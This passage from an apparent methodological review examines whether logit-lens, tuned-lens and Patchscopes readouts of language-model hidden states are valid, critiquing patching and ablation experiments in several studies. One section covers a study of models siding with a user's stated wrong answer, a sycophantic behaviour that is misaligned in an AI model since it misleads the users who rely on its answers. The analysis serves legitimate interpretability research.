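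| Alignment is high on a logic benchmark with clear steps | 0.914 for Llama | Yes, if the answer rarely appears in the text | Yes, if it appears early |
| Alignment varies widely between tests | 0.044 to 0.916 | Yes | Yes |
| Patchscopes confirms what the lens detects | 0.0% lens-only detections at mid-depth | Yes | No |

The match at the last layer holds by construction, so it tests the code but gives no information about earlier layers. It also shows a problem with reading the answer between steps, where the model's next token is usually the first word of another sentence. An accurate lens at the last layer should therefore give the answer a low probability there, even if the model could state it when asked. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-14B derives a minimum value of 16. The probability of the answer is 0.00 at the derivation step and 1.00 at the next step, which states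 the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may measure commitment to a token instead of knowledge of the solution.

In the comparison of correct and incorrect solutions, suppose the correct ones state the answer in the last four of ten steps and the incorrect ones never mention the correct answer. A readout that always exceeds the threshold scores 0.4 on the correct solutions and 0 on the incorrect ones, so it passes without measuring anything about the model's state. A readout that never exceeds the threshold scores 0.6 and 1, so it fails.

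The high score on the logic benchmark should be compared with a baseline. If the answer had appeared by only 8.6% of the steps, a readout that never detected it would score 0.914. A constant readout could also produce the wide range of scores, because s depends on how each model writes and on the kind of question.

No single constant passes all five checks. But Li and colleagues report the correctness check for only two models, and the readout could be stuck below the threshold for some model-benchmark pairs and above it for others.

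### What 75.6% agreement allows

Li and colleagues ran Patchscopes on 8,864 steps from three models and all seven benchmarks. At mid-depth, the logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6% of steps about whether the correct answer was detectable. On the other 24.4%, only Patchscopes detected it. The published figures leave one number open, the share of steps on which both methods detected the answer. With x for that share, the full table is:

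| | Patchscopes detects the answer | Patchscopes does not |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens detects the answer | x | 0.0% |
| Logit lens does not | 24.4% | 75.6% − x |

If x is zero, the logit lens never detected the answer, and all the agreement comes from steps on which both methods found nothing. Chance agreement would then also be 75.6%, so the corrected score would be zero. If x is 38%, the corrected score is 0.54, which would be moderate support for the lens. If x is 75.6%, Patchscopes detected the answer on every step, and the corrected score would again be zero.

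Another of their results suggests that x is fairly small, at least for Llama. In 12 of 14 Llama configurations, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the final 13% of layers. If the probability starts near zero and can't exceed 1, it averages at most about 0.2 at mid-depth in those configurations, though individual steps could still be above 0.3.

At the last layer, the lens did detect some answers, including on 1.5% of steps where Patchscopes did not. The two readouts agreed on 74.7% of steps there, and only Patchscopes detected the answer on the remaining 23.8%. Li and colleagues don't specify which layer supplies the probability for their alignment scores. If they used a late layer, the lens's failure to detect answers at mid-depth wouldn't affect the scores.

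They argue that these figures make the logit lens a conservative measure. It almost never detects the answer when Patchscopes doesn't, so its errors should be missed detections rather than false alarms. This reasoning is reasonable when the claim is that models commit early, because a lens that misses some early commitments would make them look rarer than they are, provided that it detects some and that Patchscopes is right about those.

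Li and colleagues treat their alignment scores as lower bounds, but missed detections can change a score in either direction. Correcting an answer the lens missed raises the score if the text had already stated the answer, because a mismatch becomes a match, and lowers it if the text had not. Correcting the 24.4% of steps on which only Patchscopes found the answer could therefore raise or lower alignment by up to 24.4 percentage points.

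They also compared the logit lens with a tuned lens on four combinations of model and benchmark. The two gave the same yes-or-no result on 99.2% to 100% of steps. How much this agreement means again depends on how often the lenses detect the answer. Two lenses that never detect it would agree on 100% of steps. If each detected it on 0.4% of steps, but never on the same step, they would agree on 99.2% and the chance-corrected score would be slightly below zero. If each detected it on half the steps, 99.2% agreement would give a corrected score of 0.98.

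Another reason for caution is that Li and colleagues trained this tuned lens on 30 solutions per configuration, while Belrose and colleagues used about 66 million tokens for theirs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the matrix at each layer has about 13 million entries, and 30 solutions can't determine that many. If training started from the logit lens, the tuned lens may have stayed close to it, which would make high agreement between the two almost certain. The logit lens also agrees almost perfectly with the tuned lens but differs from Patchscopes on about a quarter of steps, so the two lenses may be missing the same answers.

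### Scores near 0.9 or below 0.26

The alignment scores fall into two separate groups on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, but not on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that also has lettered options.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.916 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.904 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.897 | 0.783 |
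| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.808 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.254 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 0.245 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 0.231 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.193 | 0.789 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.128 | 0.695 |

Constant readouts could produce the MMLU-Pro pattern. If the text already contained the correct answer at 90% of steps, a readout that always exceeded the threshold would score 0.9 and one that never did would score 0.1. The two scores would add up to exactly 1 only if that share were the same for both models, so real scores would add up to only roughly 1. A share this high is possible if the search for the answer accepts a bare option letter, which could appear as soon as the text begins discussing the options.

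The Qwen2.5 results fit this explanation. The 7B and 32B models score almost the same, but the 14B model scores about 0.7 lower. A readout that works differently in one model could produce this pattern, whereas a gradual change in how models reason as they get larger would not.

Gemma 3 27B provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues sort mismatches into five overlapping types, including large jumps in the answer's probability and confident contradictions between lens and text. All 5,880 of Gemma 3 27B's mismatches were "confabulated steps", their term for mismatches where the probability changes by less than 0.02. The lens never committed two or more steps ahead of the text. A probability stuck below the threshold would produce this result. If that happened, the 0.128 on MMLU-Pro means the text already contained the correct answer at 87% of steps.

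Li and colleagues attribute this collapse to logit soft-capping, which limits the size of each score and so compresses the probabilities. But according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2's soft-capping with another technique, so the cause is uncertain. Li and colleagues treat the collapse as specific to the 27B model and report that confabulated steps still make up 56.5% of mismatches without that model. However, they keep its alignment scores in the main average.

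There are signs of a silent readout in other models too. In the 32B DeepSeek-R1 model, the probability of the correct answer on MMLU-Pro was lower at the last layer than at the first. Li and colleagues describe early-layer probabilities as close to chance, so the last-layer probability probably seldom exceeded 0.3. They also found that the text tended to reach the answer before the lens did on MMLU-Pro, and that 99.4% of the confabulated steps on this benchmark came from solutions in which the lens did not commit at least two steps before the text. Most of these mismatches must therefore come from cases where the lens either led by a single step or hadn't detected an answer already in the text. Their usual interpretation of confabulated steps, "post-commitment continuation", doesn't describe the second case.

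Varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the average score of the eight models other than Gemma by less than 0.003. Li and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness. A constant readout would be just as stable, but so would one that jumps between probabilities near 0 and 1, as several of their examples do. (The averages in this test were about 0.556, whereas the main results for the same eight models average 0.627, so the test may have used different steps or weights.)

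Other evidence counts against constant readouts. The lens clearly responds to the text in some cases, as in the Qwen2.5-14B example. In a sample of 314 solutions with confabulated steps, the answer's probability averaged 0.85 at those steps, so the lens was detecting the answer. But the sample may not be typical. It contains only 1,704 of roughly 100,000 confabulated steps, and it averages more than five per solution, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that about 85% of all confabulated steps come from solutions without a lead of two steps.

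The GPQA-Diamond scores are harder to explain. If option letters appear early in the text and the lens is silent in five of the models, those models should score low on both benchmarks. Perhaps the text search treated the two answer formats differently, or the correct letter appeared less often because the models got more of the GPQA questions wrong. Li and colleagues also show a Gemma 3 27B solution from GPQA-Diamond and describe the lens and the text as reaching the answer together, which shouldn't happen if the lens is always silent in that model.

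Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model tested separately, scored only 0.101 on MMLU-Pro. Its mismatches were of several types, so its readout can't have been constant on every benchmark, but it could have been constant on MMLU-Pro. The same model scored 0.926 on the planning benchmark ProsQA, where the nine main models scored between 0.044 and 0.365. Li and colleagues don't explain this contrast, which is another near-complementary one.

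The readouts in the high group may not always exceed the threshold. In Llama, the answer's probability on MMLU-Pro rose only eightfold between the first and last layers, so it would have to start at almost 0.04 to reach the threshold of 0.3. If it started near zero, Llama's readout also stayed mostly below the threshold, and Llama's score of 0.904 would mean that the correct answer rarely appeared in the model's text. The two groups could then differ in how the models write rather than in what the lens detects.

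Li and colleagues also cut solutions short at a confabulated step and had the model answer immediately. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher than when they cut at a nearby step. This suggests the lens identifies steps after which further reasoning is unnecessary. But if the lens shows no answer, every mismatch is a step where the text already contains the correct answer, and cutting there would probably raise accuracy too.

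Three numbers for each model and benchmark would settle the question: the share of steps at which the lens detected the answer, the share at which the text contained it, and the share at which both were true. The outcome matters little for the overall average, which only rises from 0.619 to 0.636 without MMLU-Pro. It matters more for the comparison between the 32B models. DeepSeek-R1 training seems to lower alignment by 0.106 at that size, but Li and colleagues point out that the difference shrinks to 0.012 without MMLU-Pro.

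## What interventions on hidden states add

Two readouts may agree because they favour the same label, and neither shows whether the model uses the information it decodes. In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running, let the remaining layers finish, and measure how the output changes. They often use interventions to support the claim that a model holds the correct answer in its middle layers and then gives another. Label counts can't test whether the model switched answers in this way, because a state may contain information that never affects the output.

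### Copying a state and removing a direction

Activation patching copies a vector from a run on a donor prompt into the same place in a run on a recipient prompt. The mechanics are those of Patchscopes, but the aim is to see how the recipient's answer changes, not to decode the vector. The usual measure is

recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

where each term might be the probability of the correct answer. Recovery is 0% if the patch has no effect and 100% if it raises the recipient's probability to the donor's.

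Direction ablation needs only one run. It subtracts the part of the state that lies along a chosen direction, such as a label's row in the output matrix. With d for the direction (scaled to length 1) and α for the strength,

new state = h − α (h · d) d

The original state contains an amount h · d of the direction d, and an intervention of strength α leaves (1 − α) times that amount. A strength of 1 therefore removes the direction. A strength of 10 leaves −9 times the original amount, which is a large push the opposite way.

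Both methods measure the model's real output, so a biased lens can't distort the result. But a successful intervention is weak evidence about the lens's accuracy. Suppose the logit lens favours A on every question at layer 10 because of a coordinate mismatch, while the state holds the correct answer in a form that later layers can use. Copying the state from a question whose answer is B into one whose answer is C would make the model answer B, even though the lens favours A on both questions.

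The choice of donor also affects what a patch can show. If the donor is a run in which the model answers correctly, the patch shows that the state from that run contains something useful, but not that the failing run also had the answer.

### An accuracy of 100% on nothing but dogs

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied what happens when all the worked examples in a prompt have the same label. The main task was to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". In one condition, all eight examples had the label "cat" and the test item described a dog. In the control, the example labels were balanced.

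The logit lens gave about 100% accuracy at layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, in both conditions. Accuracy then fell to 0% by layer 14 with the all-"cat" examples, but only to 49% in the control. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in the middle of the network and later layers override it.

However, every test item in this measurement was a dog. Liu defines accuracy as the share of dog items for which "dog" is more probable than "cat", because the all-"cat" examples would make cat items trivially easy. A readout that always output "dog" would also score 100%. With only one correct label, ground-truth dominance is the share of items on which the readout outputs "dog". Chance agreement also has the same value at every layer. At layers 9 to 11, the dominant-label fraction is therefore about 1 and the argmax entropy about 0.

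The control gives another reason for doubt. If the middle layers recognised nearly every dog, the model would have to lose half of these correct answers later, even when the examples were balanced. If the readout instead favoured "dog" in the middle layers regardless of the description, the number of correct answers could fall without any loss of knowledge. The logit lens showed this preference in Lee and colleagues' test with photographs.

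The late fall to 0% is much better supported, since it also appears in the model's final output. Liu found similar collapses in six models, and reversing the labels in Pythia models had the same effect on cat items. But the reversed-label test covers only final outputs. Running the lens on cat items at layers 9 to 11 of Llama would show whether it ever produces "cat" there.

### Does comparing two conditions cancel the preference?

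Liu acknowledges that the logit lens can be biased, but argues that comparing the conditions controls for this because both use the same lens and target word. This is true of the raw scores, but not of accuracy when a shared preference pushes both conditions to the ceiling.

As an invented example, suppose the lens favours "dog" by 5 at layer 10, the all-"cat" examples lower the dog-minus-cat score by 3, and the test description has no effect. The score then averages 5 in the control and 2 with the all-"cat" examples. If random variation between prompts is small, "dog" scores higher on every prompt in both conditions. Now suppose the lens no longer favours either label by layer 14. The averages are then 0 and −3, so "dog" scores higher on about half the control prompts and on none of the prompts with all-"cat" examples.

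This reproduces the published pattern of 100% and 100%, then 49% and 0%, although the states contain nothing about the animal. The examples lower the score by 3 at both layers, which differ only in the preference that the conditions share.

Subtracting one condition's raw scores from the other's would cancel the preference and also the evidence from the description, because the same descriptions appear in both conditions. This would leave the effect of the worked examples. To find out whether a layer identifies the animal, researchers have to compare dog and cat items within the same condition.

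The reply is valid for a different result. The two curves also separate at layer 3, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, and a preference common to both conditions can't cause a difference between them. The separation is good evidence that the example labels influence the decoded state early on, but it doesn't show whether the state contains the right answer.

### What the 89.2% recovery measures

Liu bases the causal claim on activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. For each dog item, the patch copied the attention sublayer's output at the last token from a prompt with balanced labels into the prompt with eight "cat" labels. The attention sublayer is the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions. In Llama, patching the five most effective layers recovered 89.2% of the gap in the probability of "dog" across 200 cases, while patching the best three recovered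 41.9%.

Patching all 16 layers was guaranteed to recover 100%. The last token is the same in both prompts, and earlier text can affect that position only through attention, so replacing every attention output there reproduces the control run exactly. The results for smaller sets of layers are informative because they are not guaranteed in this way.

The five patched layers were 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15. Adding layers 7 and 10 to the other three more than doubled the recovery. They should have added little if layers 9 to 11 already held the correct answer in both conditions and only later layers overrode it. The example labels therefore seem to affect the computation in or before the layers where both accuracies are 100%, and a readout already at 100% would not show this.

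The patch may also carry something more general than the answer for one item. In Pythia-1B, patching three layers raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control's 0.443, for a recovery of 98.4%. When Liu used the average activation from the other control items instead of the matching one, recovery rose to 108.1%, so the effect doesn't require information about the particular description. If the other items were also dogs, the average could encode that the item is a dog or merely that "dog" is one of the labels. A donor prompt with balanced labels and a cat description would distinguish these explanations.

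The effect of a simple correction to the output also suggests label preference. The placeholder correction from *Calibrate Before Use* raised Pythia-1B's accuracy with all-"cat" examples from 0% to 60%. Liu counts the remaining 40-point shortfall as a failure that calibration can't repair. But in the main comparison, the same model gets only 56% with balanced examples and no correction, so the shortfall may not come from the one-sided labels. Since the test items are all dogs, correcting too strongly towards "dog" would also raise the score.

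### Correct answers that rank below another token

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, use a less restrictive test of whether a wrong answer hides a correct one. They put 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A correct answer counts as readable if, between 40% and 90% of the network's depth, its first token scores higher than all of up to eight decoys. The decoys are answers to other questions of the same kind, so a model can't pass just by recognising that a question asks for a city.

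They applied this test with three readers: the logit lens, a linear translator similar to the tuned lens, and a classifier trained to separate correct answers from decoys. They also trained a control classifier in which a random candidate was treated as the correct answer. The table gives results for questions where the correct token didn't rank first among words and numbers at the final layer.

| Reader | Share of failures with a readable answer |
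|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Linear translator | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained classifier | 27.2–30.8% |
| Classifier trained on random answers | 10.0–14.9% |
| First three readers together | 9.8–16.0% |

With eight decoys, random guessing would pass on one question in nine, or 11%, and the control is close to this. The other readers do much better, but they agree only partly on individual questions. Ruscio and Thompson therefore describe an answer as readable by a named reader and don't claim that the model knows it.

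The random control doesn't fully rule out a label preference. Suppose one answer is correct for 30% of the failed questions of some kind. A readout that always ranked this answer first would pass on 30% of them, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on real answers could learn that this answer is often correct, while training on random candidates would remove both this pattern and the facts. Ruscio and Thompson note that their control does not permute labels across facts. Shuffling the correct answers among questions of the same kind would keep each answer's frequency and give a better baseline.

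The main intervention changes how far the final, normalised state points along the correct token's row of the output matrix, setting this amount to the median among questions the model answers correctly. The correct token then ranked first in 83.0–92.2% of failures. Moving the state equally far in a random direction achieved this in at most 0.6%.

The edit uses the answer key to raise one token's score by a chosen amount. Raising a wrong city's score far enough would make it win too, so a recovered answer is not evidence that the failing state already held it. The outcome follows almost entirely from arithmetic. For each question, Ruscio and Thompson calculated in advance whether the original winner would still beat the correct token after the edit. No question recovered when they calculated that it would, and at most four questions per model failed when they calculated that it would not.

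Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures in which the correct token trailed by a similar amount. When failures were classified with the logit lens reader, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points. They should have recovered more often if readable answers were nearly selected. A high recovery rate therefore can't validate the readers, which Ruscio and Thompson treat as a separate source of evidence.

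They also split the final scores into an average and a question-specific part, similar to the label offset and varying part described earlier. In 67–82% of failures, the average favoured the wrong token that won, and common tokens tended to have higher averages. Removing a direction associated with token frequency recovered only 1.7–5.4% of the correct tokens, compared with 0.5–2.1% for a random change of the same size. A preference for common words contributes to these errors, but removing the part of it captured by this direction rarely lets the correct answer win.

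The full answer is often wrong even when the first token is recovered. When the models continued writing after the main edit, they gave a correct full answer to 30.5–38.0% of the failed questions.

### A conclusion that came from normalising twice

An earlier version of the study divided the models into two groups, depending on whether raising the correct token's score could repair their errors. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew this conclusion after finding an error in the readout. Their code normalised the last hidden state again after the software had already applied the final normalisation.

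The normalisation used in these models rescales the vector and multiplies each coordinate by a trained weight. Normalising twice applies each weight twice, so coordinates with large weights count too much on every question. This readout artifact can add a fixed preference for some tokens and weaken the evidence for others.

On 50 questions per model, the top token from the faulty readout matched the model's actual top token 16–88% of the time, compared with 96–100% after the correction. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest match. In the earlier version, raising the correct token's score almost never changed Qwen2.5-3B's choice, whereas in the new version it recovers 90.7% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson also changed the prompts and the set of questions, so they don't attribute the whole difference to the error. They now judge each question separately instead of sorting models into groups.

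The faulty state also affected the interventions, because Ruscio and Thompson originally calculated the results from it without running the model. In the new version, they apply the edit during generation, and the first token matches the calculated one in 97.4–100% of cases. Comparing the last-layer readout with the model's output, as Li and colleagues did, would have exposed the mistake.

### Testing the layer that the lens points to

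Ruscio and Thompson also patched states between different wordings of the same question. They copied the last token's state, as it entered the final quarter of the layers, from a wording the model answered correctly to one it didn't. This made the correct token rank first in 55.6–88.9% of the failing prompts, while a state from a different question did so in 0–12.0%. A general preference for some label, or a better prompt format, would have helped in both cases, so the patch must carry information about the particular fact. *In-Context Fixation* lacks this control, although Ruscio and Thompson's results come from only 18 to 45 pairs per model.

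They also tested the lens more directly by patching the layer where the logit lens gave the correct token its highest probability, then repeating the patch at a random layer from the same middle range. If the lens had identified the layer where the answer was most available, patching that layer should have worked better. The advantage was between 0 and 22 percentage points, and it was not significant in any model after correction for multiple tests.

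This is weak evidence against the lens. The samples were small, two models came close to significance, and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. For some prompts, Ruscio and Thompson also used the middle of the range because they hadn't measured the best layer. But the result means that successful patching at the layer selected with the lens doesn't show that the layer is special.

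Ruscio and Thompson then removed the correct token's direction at the same layer, using 60 readable failures per model. The token's final lead over its rival fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while subtracting an equal amount of a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. This shows that the direction affects the correct token's score, but not that the lens picked out that token for a good reason, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every token's row and should leave all their scores almost unchanged. Removing a decoy's direction would be a harder test. They consider this ablation provisional, because repeated question texts may have led them to assign some questions the wrong layer.

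### A patch at the end of the network

A model may not yet favour the correct answer halfway through the network. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added remarks such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. They used the logit lens to follow the scores of the correct option and the user's option in Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 1 to 10, neither was strongly ahead. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct option gained if the question had no such remark, but adding the remark made the user's option gain instead.

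They conclude that the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer when the remark is present. Their readout therefore suggests that the opinion prevents the correct answer from emerging, although the title refers to truth being overridden. This pattern differs from the rise and fall that Liu describes.

A fixed letter preference is less of a problem here because the user's letter is a randomly chosen wrong option. If correct answers were also spread evenly across the letters, a lens that always favoured A would give the correct option and the user's option similar average scores, as in the early layers. That preference could not explain why the scores separate in later layers.

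Wang and colleagues then patched states between the prompts with and without the remark. Copying the state from the plain prompt reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and copying it the other way raised agreement to 47%. But they patched at layer 32, the end of the network, where they report the largest difference between the two prompts' output probabilities. A patch there replaces the result of nearly all the computation, so the model should give the same answer as it does to the prompt the state came from.

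The numbers fit this explanation. When users also stated their level of expertise, Llama agreed with them on 46–49% of questions, so 47% is about the full effect of an opinion. If the 36% is a drop in percentage points, about 12% agreement would remain. A model that answered 64% of the plain questions correctly and spread its errors evenly over three wrong options would also match the user's option about 12% of the time by chance. The patch therefore confirms little beyond the difference between the two outputs. Patching at layer 15 and again at layer 20 would test the turning point that the lens indicates.

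*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* also uses patching to explain why models miscount letters, and attributes the errors to components in the last two layers that lower the correct count's score. On 10,000 prompts balanced between the counts 1, 2 and 3, the Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave "1" as their final answer, and accuracy was close to 33%.

The patching experiment keeps only prompt pairs where, in the donor run, the correct count scores higher than the average of its two main rivals. In a model that favours "1", this filter will tend to select words where 1 is correct, so the selected pairs may be of little use for explaining why the model fails on 2 and 3. Counting the correct answers among these pairs would show how serious the problem is. The study also gives larger effects more weight when it averages the results. If a component had an effect of +0.1 on nine prompts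 and −0.9 on the tenth, its ordinary average would be zero, but its weighted average would be −0.4, which would look like suppression.

### Ablation at up to ten times full strength

Li and colleagues use direction ablation to argue that their logit lens detects something the model relies on. They subtracted the direction given by the answer token's row of the output matrix from the last token's hidden state, at four layers between 50% and 97% of the network's depth. They tested each of two 7B models on 60 questions per benchmark and each of two 32B models on 20, using strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10. For each result, they report the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The table gives the share of answers that switched between correct and incorrect, as a range over the four layers.

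| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7–23% | 5–8% | 0–7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5–12% | 25–38% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5–25% | 10–30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 10–40% | 10–55% | 5–10% |

The 55% result comes from layer 55 of 64 and represents 11 of 20 questions, so its 95% interval runs from about 34% to 74%. That interval is too optimistic because the result is the highest of 48, and each was chosen from four strengths. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reporting the strongest effect may overstate its size.

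Only strength 1 removes the direction. Strengths 3, 5 and 10 leave −2, −4 and −9 times the original amount, and changes this large could disrupt the model's writing whichever token they target. In one example at strength 5, the model began a sensible solution and then repeated a fragment of the answer word. At strength 10, another response consisted almost entirely of this kind of repetition. Removing a token's direction should make the token less likely, yet Li and colleagues regard the repetition as a sign that the manipulation worked. The cause might be that the state originally had a negative amount of the direction, which a strength above 1 would make positive.

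A comparison with another label would show whether the effect is specific. Suppose the readout gives A and researchers ablate A's direction. If an equally large push along B's direction changes just as many answers, the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to such pushes but doesn't show that the readout identified the right label. The two pushes must move the state the same distance, which may require different values of α, because the same α moves the state less along a direction in which it has a smaller component. In their account of the ablation, Li and colleagues report no comparison with another label's direction or a random one.

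Some of Li and colleagues' examples raise doubts about the ablation's specificity. In one response, the ablation cut the last letter from both "impus" and "wumpus", two different invented words. In another, it turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Li and colleagues conclude that the ablated direction had caused the wrong answer. But their readout was of the correct answer, which suggests that they ablated the correct answer's direction. If so, it is hard to explain how losing that answer made the response correct.

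The length limit may also have changed some answers. The new responses could have at most 256 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B's usual solutions on ProsQA had an average length of 2,800. Even if that figure counts characters rather than tokens, most solutions would probably exceed the limit, and a truncated solution may contain no final answer. Truncation should have a similar effect at every layer, so it could account for much of the 25% minimum in this model, but not for the rise from 10% to 55% in the 32B model. Running the model with the same limit and no ablation would show how many answers the limit alone changes.

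The results also do not resolve the constant-readout problem from the previous section. Li and colleagues did not run the ablation on MMLU-Pro, where their alignment scores fell into two groups. Only one of the three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, has fixed option letters, and the average change there was about 3%.

### Interventions that can test a readout

An intervention is evidence about the readout only if the readout predicts which of two interventions should have the larger effect. Most of these experiments do not meet this condition, so they test something other than the readout.

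| Intervention | Comparison | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs from balanced prompts, Liu | Other sets of layers | Where the example labels have their effect |
| Setting the correct token's final score, Ruscio and Thompson | Random direction | The last step from state to output |
| State from a successful wording, Ruscio and Thompson | State from a different question | Information about the fact in the donor's state |
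| The same patch at the lens's best layer, Ruscio and Thompson | Random layer in the same range | The lens's choice of layer |
| Removing the correct token's direction, Ruscio and Thompson | Random direction | The direction |
| Swapping states at layer 32, Wang and colleagues | The reverse swap | The end of the network |
| Ablation of the answer's direction, Li and colleagues | Other layers and strengths | The direction, with an unknown amount of general disruption |

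No patch that restores correct answers takes its donor state from a failing run. To test whether a model had the answer and lost it, researchers could take the layer-10 states from two prompts with the same all-"cat" examples, one describing a dog and one a cat, and copy each into the same neutral prompt. If the model answered "dog" with the first state and "cat" with the second, the failing run must have contained the difference between the animals. If it answered "dog" both times, the patch would not show that the state distinguished them.

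The same pair of states would test the lens. A readout that gives "dog" for both has a fixed preference, even if the patch shows that the states differ. If the lens readout and the patched output both change with the animal across many such pairs, including when the labels are reversed, a fixed preference can't explain their agreement.
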